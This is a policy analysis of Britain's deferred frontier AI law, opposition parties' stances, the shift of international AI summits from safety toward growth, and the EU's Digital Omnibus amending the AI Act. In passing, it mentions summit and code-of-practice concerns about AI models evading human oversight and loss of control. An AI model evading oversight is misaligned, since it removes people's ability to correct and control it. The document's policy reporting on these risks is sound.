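The rules of the House of Commons normally set aside 20 days in each session on which opposition parties choose the subject and can force a vote. The largest opposition party, since 2024 the Conservatives, controls 17 of these days, and the second largest, the Liberal Democrats, controls three. Smaller parties have none by right and depend on questions, amendments and debates called by others. Any opposition party can try to amend the motion thanking the King for his speech, which is the usual way to protest that a government has left something out.

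The test is fair only from late 2025. Before then, the government could easily have answered an opposition motion condemning the abandonment of the law by saying that a consultation was coming. That answer was much weaker after the November exchange in the Lords, and the King's Speech of May 2026 gave every party an obvious opportunity to object.

### The Conservatives attacked the delay but did not ask for the law

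Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives in the December 2025 debate, quoted the manifesto's broken promise of "binding regulation" and called the government "completely inconsistent". He said that ministers had repeatedly put off a decision and that the uncertainty damaged public confidence in AI and discouraged investment.

Both of these harms would end if Labour either passed the law or openly gave it up. Spencer did not say which he preferred, but the rest of his speech suggests that he leaned towards giving it up. He warned ministers against following the EU. In answer to MPs who had spoken about existential risk, he called the idea that hostile states would respect international protocols on AI "naive at best". He asked for cheaper energy, more investment and lawful access to data for training models, and closed by asking the minister about support for the AI industry's growth.

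Spencer did press the government on chatbots that encourage suicide and on deepfakes in elections, but he treated these as specific harms that needed specific rules, which was close to Labour's position by then. He also claimed credit for his party for the Bletchley Park summit and AISI.

No other Conservative spoke in that debate. Earlier in the year, the Conservative backbencher Sir John Whittingdale asked when the government would bring forward its proposals on AI. The minister Chris Bryant replied that it would do so once it had some. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Whittingdale then turned to the creative industries and the licensing of their work, not dangerous models.

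The Conservatives' direction became clearer on 6 July 2026, when their leader, Kemi Badenoch, told a conference in Westminster that Britain must not "overregulate to the point where the companies don't even come here" (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). She compared AI to the internet of the 1990s and said that Britain should aim to be "ahead of the pack". She also said, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it." She probably meant the spread of the technology, not models evading their operators. Still, a Conservative government had founded AISI partly to find out how people might keep control of such models, and the worries Badenoch now stated were electricity prices and London's capital markets.

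Her warning did not mention Labour's frontier law by name, and a rule for a handful of developers need not be overregulation. But a party that wanted the law would be unlikely to stress the dangers of overregulation two months after the government left it out of the King's Speech. There is no known record of a Conservative opposition-day motion, amendment or vote calling for the law. The Conservatives complained about the delay and could have forced a vote, so neither inattention nor lack of time explains their restraint. The best explanation is that they agreed with the outcome.

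### The Liberal Democrats asked for a bill

Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat technology spokeswoman, took the opposite position in the same December debate. She asked when the AI Bill would come to Parliament and said, "We really need it." She also called for a digital bill of rights and an AI safety agency that Britain could host. She said that renaming the AI Safety Institute had undermined both safety and security, which she saw as different things.

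In the Lords, her party colleague Lord Clement-Jones had pressed ministers on the subject in July 2025, quoting Kyle's own warning from that February about powerful tools and the people who misuse them. These front-bench objections, made over several months, count against the claim that no party contested the change.

However, most of Collins's speech was about chatbots, deepfakes, fraud and the loss of trust online, and she described safety mainly as a consumer issue. She mentioned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, only in passing. A Liberal Democrat bill might therefore have looked quite different from the one Labour had promised. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat backbencher, doubted that Parliament could sensibly regulate a technology. He compared it to regulating the wheel instead of the car, and Narayan cited the comparison in support of the government's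 approach.

The Liberal Democrats had three opposition days in a normal session. No record has surfaced of the party using one on the AI bill or seeking a vote on the bill's omission from the 2026 King's Speech. The party wanted a law and objected to its deferral, but apparently ranked it below other causes.

### Reform UK, the SNP and the Greens

No MP from Reform UK, the Scottish National Party (SNP) or the Greens spoke on 10 December 2025, and no front-bench statement, motion or amendment on the promised law has been found from any of the three parties. Their silence that afternoon is weak evidence of whether they objected. Judging that properly would require a full search of their manifestos, written questions and other speeches, which might well find relevant statements.

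Lack of opportunity is a better excuse for these parties than for the Conservatives, since none of them is entitled to an opposition day. But other small groups managed to speak. Four independents contributed to the December debate, which one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, had secured. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, asked for a global ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that they can do it safely. He also wanted Britain to use the influence it had shown at Bletchley Park to bring the United States and China into negotiations.

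### The dissenters wanted different laws

Lord Holmes kept the question before Parliament with a private member's bill, which he proposed without government backing. He first introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023, when his own party was in government, and the Lords debated it in March 2024. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. The bill would create an AI Authority, an independent body to coordinate existing regulators, and set requirements for transparency, intellectual property protection and public engagement.

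Holmes's argument is mainly economic. He denies that a country must choose between innovation and regulation, and cites Britain's sandbox for financial technology, which he says nearly a hundred jurisdictions have copied. He argues that businesses and citizens need to know where they stand. He also makes a point that ministers have found awkward. By their own account, they needed new primary legislation for frontier AI, copyright, the AI Growth Lab and chatbots, so they still had to legislate after declining to pass a single bill.

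However, Holmes's bill would cover AI across the whole economy, whereas Labour had promised a law aimed at a handful of developers. A minister could oppose his bill as too broad and still be bound by the promise to introduce the narrower one.

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, stayed closer to the manifesto. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to sign a statement asking the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour supporter of the statement argued for it to party members in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. The article goes much further than the manifesto, proposing to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. Its tone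 towards the government is gentle, and it praises the government's investment in AI and attributes the delay to "competing priorities".

Other Labour MPs also spoke in the December debate. Anneliese Dodds asked for a timetable for the AI bill and asked whether it would require developers to test frontier models before release and be open about safety. Her request came closest to Labour's original plan. She did not fully accept the government's assurance that the companies were keeping to their international commitments. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, promised to hold Kendall to her word on legislating where necessary. Neil Duncan-Jordan objected that a few companies were deciding the future of humanity behind closed doors.

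Labour's backbenchers were divided, though. Mark Sewards had released a chatbot version of himself for his constituents and then shut it down. He found that stricter limits made it safer but much less useful. He wanted proportionate regulation but also asked the minister to give businesses room to experiment. Luke Charters was mostly concerned with teaching children to use AI and with the quality of its medical advice.

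### Why dissent did not lead to a vote

Mohamed's debate took place in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but cannot vote on it. It therefore ended with a resolution that the House "has considered AI safety", which committed nobody to anything. Questions to ministers don't bind the government either. A week after the 2026 King's Speech, an MP asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" The exchange ended with the minister's reply that the government had delivered 75% of the Action Plan, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

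A private member's bill can in theory reach a vote, but the government controls most of the time in the Commons and can decline to give the bill any. Lord Clement-Jones, who sympathised with Holmes's bill, was pessimistic that ministers would ever adopt it. Signing a statement puts even less pressure on the government. About a hundred members signed ControlAI's statement, out of well over a thousand in the two houses, and Labour signatories could ask their government to keep its promise without voting against it.

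In 2025, peers led by the crossbencher Baroness Kidron demanded that AI developers disclose the copyrighted work used to train their models. They got further because they had a precise text, the support of a large and famous industry, and a government bill to amend, the Data (Use and Access) Bill. They sent the bill back to the Commons repeatedly, so MPs could not avoid voting on the demand. The Commons rejected their amendments each time, and on 11 June 2025 the peers gave way in return for a government report on copyright and AI.

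No comparable attempt on frontier safety has come to light. Supporters of a frontier law had no single text to support, since Holmes wanted a general regulator, Dodds wanted mandatory tests, and ControlAI's supporters ranged from people who wanted the manifesto promise kept to people who wanted a ban. They also lacked the backing of an industry with money at stake.

An opposition front bench could have made up for some of this. It could have drafted a motion using the words of Labour's manifesto, chosen the day and told its MPs to vote for it. Labour's large majority would probably have defeated the motion, but Labour MPs would have had to vote against their own manifesto or defy their whips, and the signatories of ControlAI's statement would have had to choose publicly whether to support it. Only the Conservatives had plenty of days on which to do this, and they did not want the law passed.

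### Did the Conservatives have anything to concede?

Before the 2024 election, Pinsent Masons contrasted the Conservatives' reliance on existing regulators and voluntary commitments with Labour's promise of binding rules. This suggests that the Conservatives had never wanted a binding law. If so, their restraint after 2024 was consistent, and it would be misleading to say that they gave way.

There is some evidence that the Conservatives were also open to binding rules. Observers widely expected their rumoured AI law to make the leading developers' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*. Labour was planning almost exactly the same thing. Bird & Bird says the Conservatives had said they would consider binding measures but had no short-term plans for them. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, reminded MPs in the December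 debate that Rishi Sunak had said AI companies could not be left to mark their own homework.

The rumours did not amount to a policy, and Sunak lost office before anyone could see whether he would act on them. Labour gave up a promise on which it had won an election, while the Conservatives at most gave up an option they had been considering.

Labour and the Conservatives converged on this question, almost entirely because Labour changed its position. In July 2024 Labour was committed to binding rules for frontier developers and the Conservatives were not. By July 2026 neither party was proposing any. This required no bargain between them, because the Conservatives got the outcome they preferred without putting pressure on Labour. If a Conservative draft bill from before the 2024 election came to light, this judgement would change, because it would mean that both parties had planned a frontier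 law and dropped it.

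## How did the international summits move from safety to growth?

While Labour was postponing its law, the international summits that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park were also changing. Governments held four between November 2023 and February 2026, and each produced a text. These texts show which dangers governments were willing to name together and what work they set themselves, but they cannot show a loss of legal powers because none was legally binding.

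| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Host government | Britain (centre-right) | South Korea (centre-right), with Britain | France (centrist), with India | India (nationalist right) |
| Stated aims | Safe development of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Access, trust, innovation, jobs, sustainability and cooperation | Access, skills, trust, science, energy efficiency and growth |
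| Severe risks | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Help with weapons; models that evade human oversight | None named | None named |
| Undertakings | Shared research and risk-based national policies | States to propose risk thresholds; 16 firms to publish safety frameworks | A public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs | Voluntary platforms and guides |
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

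### Seoul widened the agenda and set work for Paris

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the first summit was meant to identify the next steps for developing frontier AI safely. The countries there were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In the declaration that the UK government published, they also expected to cooperate through "future international AI Safety Summits", but none of the next three meetings had that name.

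The Seoul summit, held six months later, no longer had "safety" in its title. Rishi Sunak, still Britain's prime minister, co-chaired the leaders' session with South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol. The agenda was also broader, with ministers writing about investment, public services, retraining workers and helping small firms get access to AI.

They added these subjects while continuing to discuss the dangers of AI. The ministerial statement, published by the Australian government, discusses models that could help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons. In it, ministers also planned to identify risk thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The final version of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI was due by then, and so were the 16 companies' safety frameworks, according to the UK government.

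In May 2024, the leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". This was before Labour won power in Britain and eight months before Donald Trump returned to office, so neither government can have been responsible for the name. The name didn't settle the agenda either, since "action" could have meant acting on the thresholds.

### What governments agreed in Paris

Emmanuel Macron, France's centrist president, hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as his co-chair. Macron wanted an optimistic meeting about innovation, investment, sustainability and wider access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). More than a thousand people came, including heads of government, company executives and campaigners.

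Investment pledges received a lot of attention at the summit. France said that €109 billion had been pledged for AI in the country, most of it private, and Critch and Luke cite the same figure. Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI across the EU. Pledges like these can include projects that investors had already planned, so the totals are a better guide to what the hosts wanted to advertise than to how much new money the summit raised.

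The final text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. In the version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), it has six priorities:

  - making AI accessible, to narrow digital divides;
  - keeping AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
  - helping innovation to thrive and avoiding concentrated markets;
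  - using AI in ways that benefit workers and support sustainable growth;
  - making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
  - strengthening international cooperation on governance.

The practical measures followed from this list. Founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The participants welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use, and supported a network of observatories on employment.

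The statement still mentions safety, but mostly as one of several adjectives. It says that benefiting from AI depends on "advancing Trust and Safety", but does not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control. The only risks it names are to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation.

The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. Many news reports gave a total of 60 countries, probably because they counted the two organisations. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 countries besides the two organisations, so some governments may have signed late.

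### The safety work due in Paris

Governments and companies had mixed results with the work they set themselves in Seoul. The scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, came out on time in January 2025, but the Paris statement does not mention it. Meta published its safety framework a week before the Paris summit.

The Paris statement praises the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but only "note[s]" the voluntary commitments. It does not assess whether companies had kept them, even though the meeting fell on the companies' own deadline.

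The thresholds fared worst. Ministers of 27 countries had hoped to bring proposals for them to the Paris summit, but the summit's statement contains no threshold, draft or new deadline. Officials may have continued the work elsewhere. The omission is still better evidence than the summit's change of tone that governments gave safety a lower priority, because they had planned specific safety work for this meeting and then left it out of the statement.

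### Vance's speech and the American refusal

The United States did not sign and, according to the Law Gazette, declined to explain why. Most accounts therefore infer its reasons from Vice President J. D. Vance's speech on 11 February.

This was JD Vance's first major speech abroad since taking office. Reuters reported that he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that he promised innovation, deregulation, free speech and protection for American workers. According to the Spectator's transcript, he told the other leaders that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

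Vance's main argument was economic. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. DW reported that he also cautioned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying it would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He left before Macron's closing address.

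Vance conceded that his approach did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", as quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a sympathetic opinion piece (Hodges, 2025). But he offered no plan to address them. No minister at Bletchley Park or Seoul had signed a text that treated safety as an obstacle.

Vance's speech attacked heavy regulation, but this does not fully explain the US refusal to sign the Paris statement, which contains no rules and calls for "dialogues" and a "global reflection" on governance. The administration may have objected more to the promise to keep working on information integrity, since it had made free speech one of its themes, or to the references to sustainability and inequality, but this is a guess.

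The European leaders were closer to Vance on regulation than his reception suggested. Von der Leyen said that AI had to be safe but also promised less red tape. Macron also wanted less, but argued that people would not trust AI without some regulation. Both sides wanted adoption and disagreed mainly about whether safety rules help it or slow it down.

Vance's speech against safety came too late to cause the statement's omission of severe risks. EU governments finished voting to endorse the statement on 6 February, five days before he spoke, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). American diplomats could have pressed for changes during the negotiations, but the Trump administration had been in office for less than three weeks by then, and Macron had chosen his themes earlier.

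### Why Britain's refusal is poor evidence of demotion

Britain also refused to sign. A government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

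The government repeated these reasons five months later. The Conservative peer Lord Effingham had asked about the refusal in the House of Lords, and Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, replied by letter. She also wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation" and that this legislation would have to fit within a global approach to AI security.

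Britain's refusal to sign the summit statement does not show that ministers cared less about dangerous models, because the statement contained almost nothing about them. A government that thought it too weak on security would have had a good reason not to sign. Many people still took the refusal as a sign that Britain was giving up on safety, as the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued the same day in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). The refusal may well have damaged Britain's reputation, especially since the Trump administration was the only other leading Western government that did not sign.

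But the refusal is not evidence of a strong commitment to safety either. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Neither the spokesperson's statement nor the letter described wording that Britain would have accepted. The complaint about national security is also a little odd. A note in Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the summit's scope to civil uses of AI, as at the two previous summits, and Britain had endorsed the texts of both.

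Britain's complaint can be read charitably, because national security includes more than military AI. The Bletchley Park and Seoul texts had covered terrorists, weapons and cyberattacks within the same limit, and the Paris text left all of them out. Days after the summit, Peter Kyle put "security" into AISI's name, so the complaint was at least consistent with how Britain was starting to describe its own work.

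Critics suggested two other motives. One was a wish to please Washington. When asked whether Britain was following the American lead, Keir Starmer's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. It is hard to believe that nobody in the government knew it, but that does not show that Britain and the US coordinated their refusals to sign.

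The other motive was Labour's search for growth, which Critch and Luke say explains both Britain's refusal to sign and the delayed law. Downing Street's statement that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), gives their explanation some support. But the explanation fits the text itself less well. Critch and Luke describe the text as a call for regulation, but it imposed no duties and Labour shared most of its priorities, so signing it would not have reduced Britain's growth.

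So ministers may have refused to sign because the text was too weak on security, because it did not suit Washington, or because of its tone on opportunity. Only the last reason would be direct evidence that growth had displaced safety. The signatures of 58 countries are clearer evidence of a shift, because the text they signed left out the gravest risks named in earlier summit texts.

### A missed chance, or a fairer agenda?

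Some researchers and developers were disappointed for this reason. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds frontier models, called the summit a "missed opportunity" on its final day. He wanted much more urgency because he expected extremely capable systems within a few years. Bengio, whose scientific report governments had ordered for the summit, also said it had missed a chance to take the risks seriously.

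Developers have their own interests in safety rules, since a large company may be able to afford rules that would burden its smaller rivals. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, took this worry seriously in his *Emergency blog post* and shared some of Vance's concerns about bureaucracy. But he pointed out that people outside the large companies were also warning of serious risks in the very near term. Bengio, an academic, was one of them.

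The hosts replied that earlier summits had concentrated on hypothetical disasters and neglected what most countries needed from AI or feared from it. Poorer countries might never get access to the technology, workers might lose their jobs, and a few companies in two countries might end up with most of the power. Data centres also use a great deal of electricity, and the Paris statement records that governments discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time".

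This reply is partly right. Neither the Bletchley Park declaration nor the Seoul texts mention market concentration. It matters for safety too, because a few companies that nobody can restrain are dangerous even if their models work as intended. The discussion of energy and jobs in Paris was also more thorough than at the earlier summits.

The earlier summits had also discussed the other subjects. At Bletchley Park governments supported helping developing countries, and Britain and its partners launched the AI for Development programme, to which Britain has since given £58 million. In Seoul ministers discussed retraining, shared access to AI resources, and the energy that models and data centres use.

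The reply also does not explain why the hosts had to drop severe risks. They were right to broaden the agenda, but that does not justify dropping the thresholds. Delegates can discuss electricity and biological weapons in the same two days, and a single text at Seoul had already covered both a wider set of benefits and a detailed list of dangers.

### New Delhi and the return of the Americans

India held the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026, with Modi now the sole host. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind attended. In *Key outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2026), techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, describes the successive summit titles as a move from discussing governance to putting AI to use.

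Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Officials released the declaration on 21 February, a day later than expected. It then had 88 endorsements, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and four more followed.

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, most with a voluntary project. One project is a charter on spreading access to AI, another is a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, and a third is a network of scientific institutions. The security project is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

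The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Its closest reference to the dangers of frontier AI is a remark that understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important. It favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. Participants at the Paris summit had thanked the earlier summits for their work on safety, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention that work.

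Both governments that had refused to sign in Paris endorsed this declaration. The American decision is easy to understand, since the text contains no call for regulation, repeatedly describes its projects as voluntary, and is consistent with what Vance had said a year earlier.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text is harder to explain. Britain had refused to endorse the Paris text in 2025, objecting that it was unclear about global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi text does not contain the word "governance", and it is no stronger on national security. If those objections had been decisive, Britain should have refused again or explained why they no longer mattered. The endorsement therefore casts doubt on the reasons Britain gave in 2025, and it is better evidence than the refusal that Britain had demoted safety.

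British ministers had also changed what they wanted from a summit. Before the New Delhi meeting, the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) listed Britain's aims as growth, jobs, better public services and worldwide benefits. The deputy prime minister, David Lammy, mentioned "robust and fair safety standards" once. Britain had founded the summit series to discuss catastrophic harm, and the change in aims was its own choice rather than India's or the United States'.

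The declaration may be weak and vague partly because ninety governments, among them Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States, will agree on less than 28 will. But India, China and the United States had all accepted the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park, and India had accepted the longer list of dangers in Seoul. Signing the later texts doesn't mean they had stopped believing the earlier ones, but it does show that the hosts no longer put such language at the centre of the meeting and that too few governments insisted on it.

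### What joint texts can show about parties

A government's party was a poor guide to which kind of summit it wanted. Centre-right governments in London and Seoul hosted the two that dealt with severe risks. A centrist and a nationalist then led the move towards investment and access. The Paris signatories included centre-left governments in Spain, Brazil and Australia, right-wing ones in Italy and Hungary, and China's Communist government. The two governments that refused to sign, one centre-left and one right-wing, did so "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette.

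This supports a limited version of the convergence claim. By February 2026, governments with very different politics could all endorse a declaration about spreading AI and its benefits that did not mention catastrophe. But a vague declaration requires little of the governments that endorse it, and their domestic policies can still differ widely. When the EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration, it had binding duties for frontier developers, while Britain had none. In *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, one participant described Chinese attendance in New Delhi as "almost nonexistent", because the summit clashed with the Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the declaration.

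In the United States, the change coincided with a change of party. Joe Biden's Democratic administration endorsed the texts at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Trump's Republican administration refused to endorse the one in Paris and sent Vance to criticise the emphasis on safety. The two parties' governments openly disagreed, so the American case does not fit a retreat from safety by consensus.

British Conservatives likewise endorsed the two strong texts and Labour endorsed the weakest, but the comparison is unfair to Labour because no summit produced a text like Bletchley Park's after it took office. Nobody knows whether Labour would have signed one, and these documents don't show whether a Conservative government would have rejected the New Delhi declaration.

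The summit declarations do not include the views of opposition parties. Ministers and diplomats negotiate the texts, and governments do not normally ask their parliaments to approve a declaration that is not binding. Opposition parties that disliked the Paris statement therefore had no vote on it, though they could ask the government a question, as Lord Effingham did, and wait for a reply by letter.

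## What did the EU's simplification drive remove from its AI rules, and which parties voted for it?

Unlike opposition parties at the summits, members of the European Parliament could cast recorded votes. They did so in March and June 2026 on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, chiefly by delaying and simplifying its duties. The law delayed the rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education and medical devices by a year or more and permanently relaxed some others, but it left the duties on developers of frontier models almost unchanged.

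### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the uses of AI. A use counts as "high-risk" if it falls in a listed sensitive area, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, justice or border control. It also counts if the AI is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU safety law already requires an independent check of the product, as it does for some medical devices and lifts.

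A company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, and make the system accurate, secure and open to human oversight. For instance, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants would have to check it for bias and design it so that a recruiter could overrule the ranking. These duties depend on what the system is used for, so even a fairly simple program can be high-risk.

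The second set of rules covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of these models must document each model, share information about it with the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

The part of the Act that deals with frontier safety places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to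 comply, and covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

### The Draghi report and the withdrawn liability law

Mario Draghi published *The future of European competitiveness* in September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act came into force. Ursula von der Leyen had commissioned the report from Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and called for up to €800 billion a year in extra investment. He also blamed regulation, counting about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks.

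A year later, Draghi recommended pausing the high-risk stage of the AI Act, which affected thousands of European companies, until its drawbacks were better understood. He had no such objection to the rules that already applied, and he credited the code of practice with clarifying what model developers had to do. The omnibus later made the same distinction between the two sets of rules.

By then the Commission had given up a separate 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful result. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

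The Commission's reason was plausible, because member states had shown little enthusiasm for the directive. But Axel Voss, the German centre-right member steering it through Parliament, objected strongly to the withdrawal, so not everyone in von der Leyen's own party supported it.

People injured by a defective AI product can still claim under the EU's revised product liability law, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026. It compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program, though the withdrawn directive might have. The directive would also have applied to harm from frontier systems, but it contained no duty to test them or keep them under control.

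### How Parliament and the governments changed the Commission's proposal

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of its seventh package of laws to simplify EU regulation. Companies using AI to analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications would not face the full rules until December 2027, more than a year later than planned (Euronews, 2025). The proposal came with separate changes to data protection.

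Under the proposal, December 2027 was the latest date the duties could start. They could have started sooner if the Commission had decided that technical standards and other support were ready, so companies would have had to prepare without knowing the date. Members of Parliament asked for fixed dates to make the law more predictable, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Parliament, Council and the Omnibus Showdown* (2026), and the final law has them.

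Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, also made parts of the Commission's proposal stricter. The Commission had wanted to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI and have governments encourage training instead. The final law keeps the companies' duty but weakens it. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they judge not to be risky, even when those systems operate in a high-risk area. The final law keeps this requirement but shortens the form.

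The proposal did not include the bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban on "nudification" after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as Pisonero Hernández explains in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Companies may not sell a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards.

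Twenty-one national governments commented on one draft, according to the Council of the EU's working paper *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March, thirteen days before Parliament did (AI Law Wiki, *European Parliament Adopts Position on Digital Omnibus AI Act Amendments*, 2026). The two sides had hoped to reach a deal in late April but didn't, because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

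They reached agreement in the early hours of 7 May. The Council could accept the law only with the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single political family could have passed it there alone. The Council's acceptance does not show how each government voted. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

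### Each duty before and after

The changes below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, and from the original Act.

| Duty or rule | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in listed areas, such as hiring and policing | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
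| High-risk AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Under the machinery law, which must gain equivalent rules by 2 August 2028 |
| Definition of a safety component | Left "safety function" undefined | Covers functions meant to prevent or reduce danger, and parts whose failure would endanger people or property |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support training but need not guarantee a level |
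| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Registration of systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk | Required | Required, with less information |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises | All small and medium-sized firms |
| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Developers of high-risk systems could use it exceptionally | Other developers and users may do so too, where strictly necessary |
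| AI-made intimate imagery without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Documentation, copyright and training-data duties for general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk | From 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines on developers of general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
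| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission could formally approve it for the whole EU | The Commission loses that power; developers may still rely on a code judged adequate |
| Supervision of systems built on a company's own general-purpose model | EU-level, if the same company made both | Also EU-level if two companies in the same group made them, with some exceptions |

The omnibus did more than delay rules. It also rolled back the duty to ensure that staff understood AI, which had applied since February 2025, although an independent guide to the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, claims that nothing already in force was rolled back. Lawmakers also gave the Commission until August 2027 to identify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. The Commission can then limit the Act's duties for those products, provided that overall protection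 does not fall.

### Were the missing standards a good enough reason?

The Commission argued for delay because the technical standards supporting the Act were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise companies and approve the organisations that check products. The Act states its requirements in general terms, for example that a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into technical specifications, so that a company that followed a standard could presume it was obeying the law.

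If the duties had started on time, a small maker of recruitment software would have had to work out what the law meant, perhaps with expensive lawyers, and then redo the work when the standards came out. A regulator in one country might have accepted its solution while a regulator in another rejected it. Lawmakers said they set the new dates because of these problems, and maintained that the changes would not reduce protection.

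Critics argue that a delay removes protection from anyone harmed in the meantime. Pisonero Hernández reports that the Greens and The Left told Parliament there had been no need to reopen the Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

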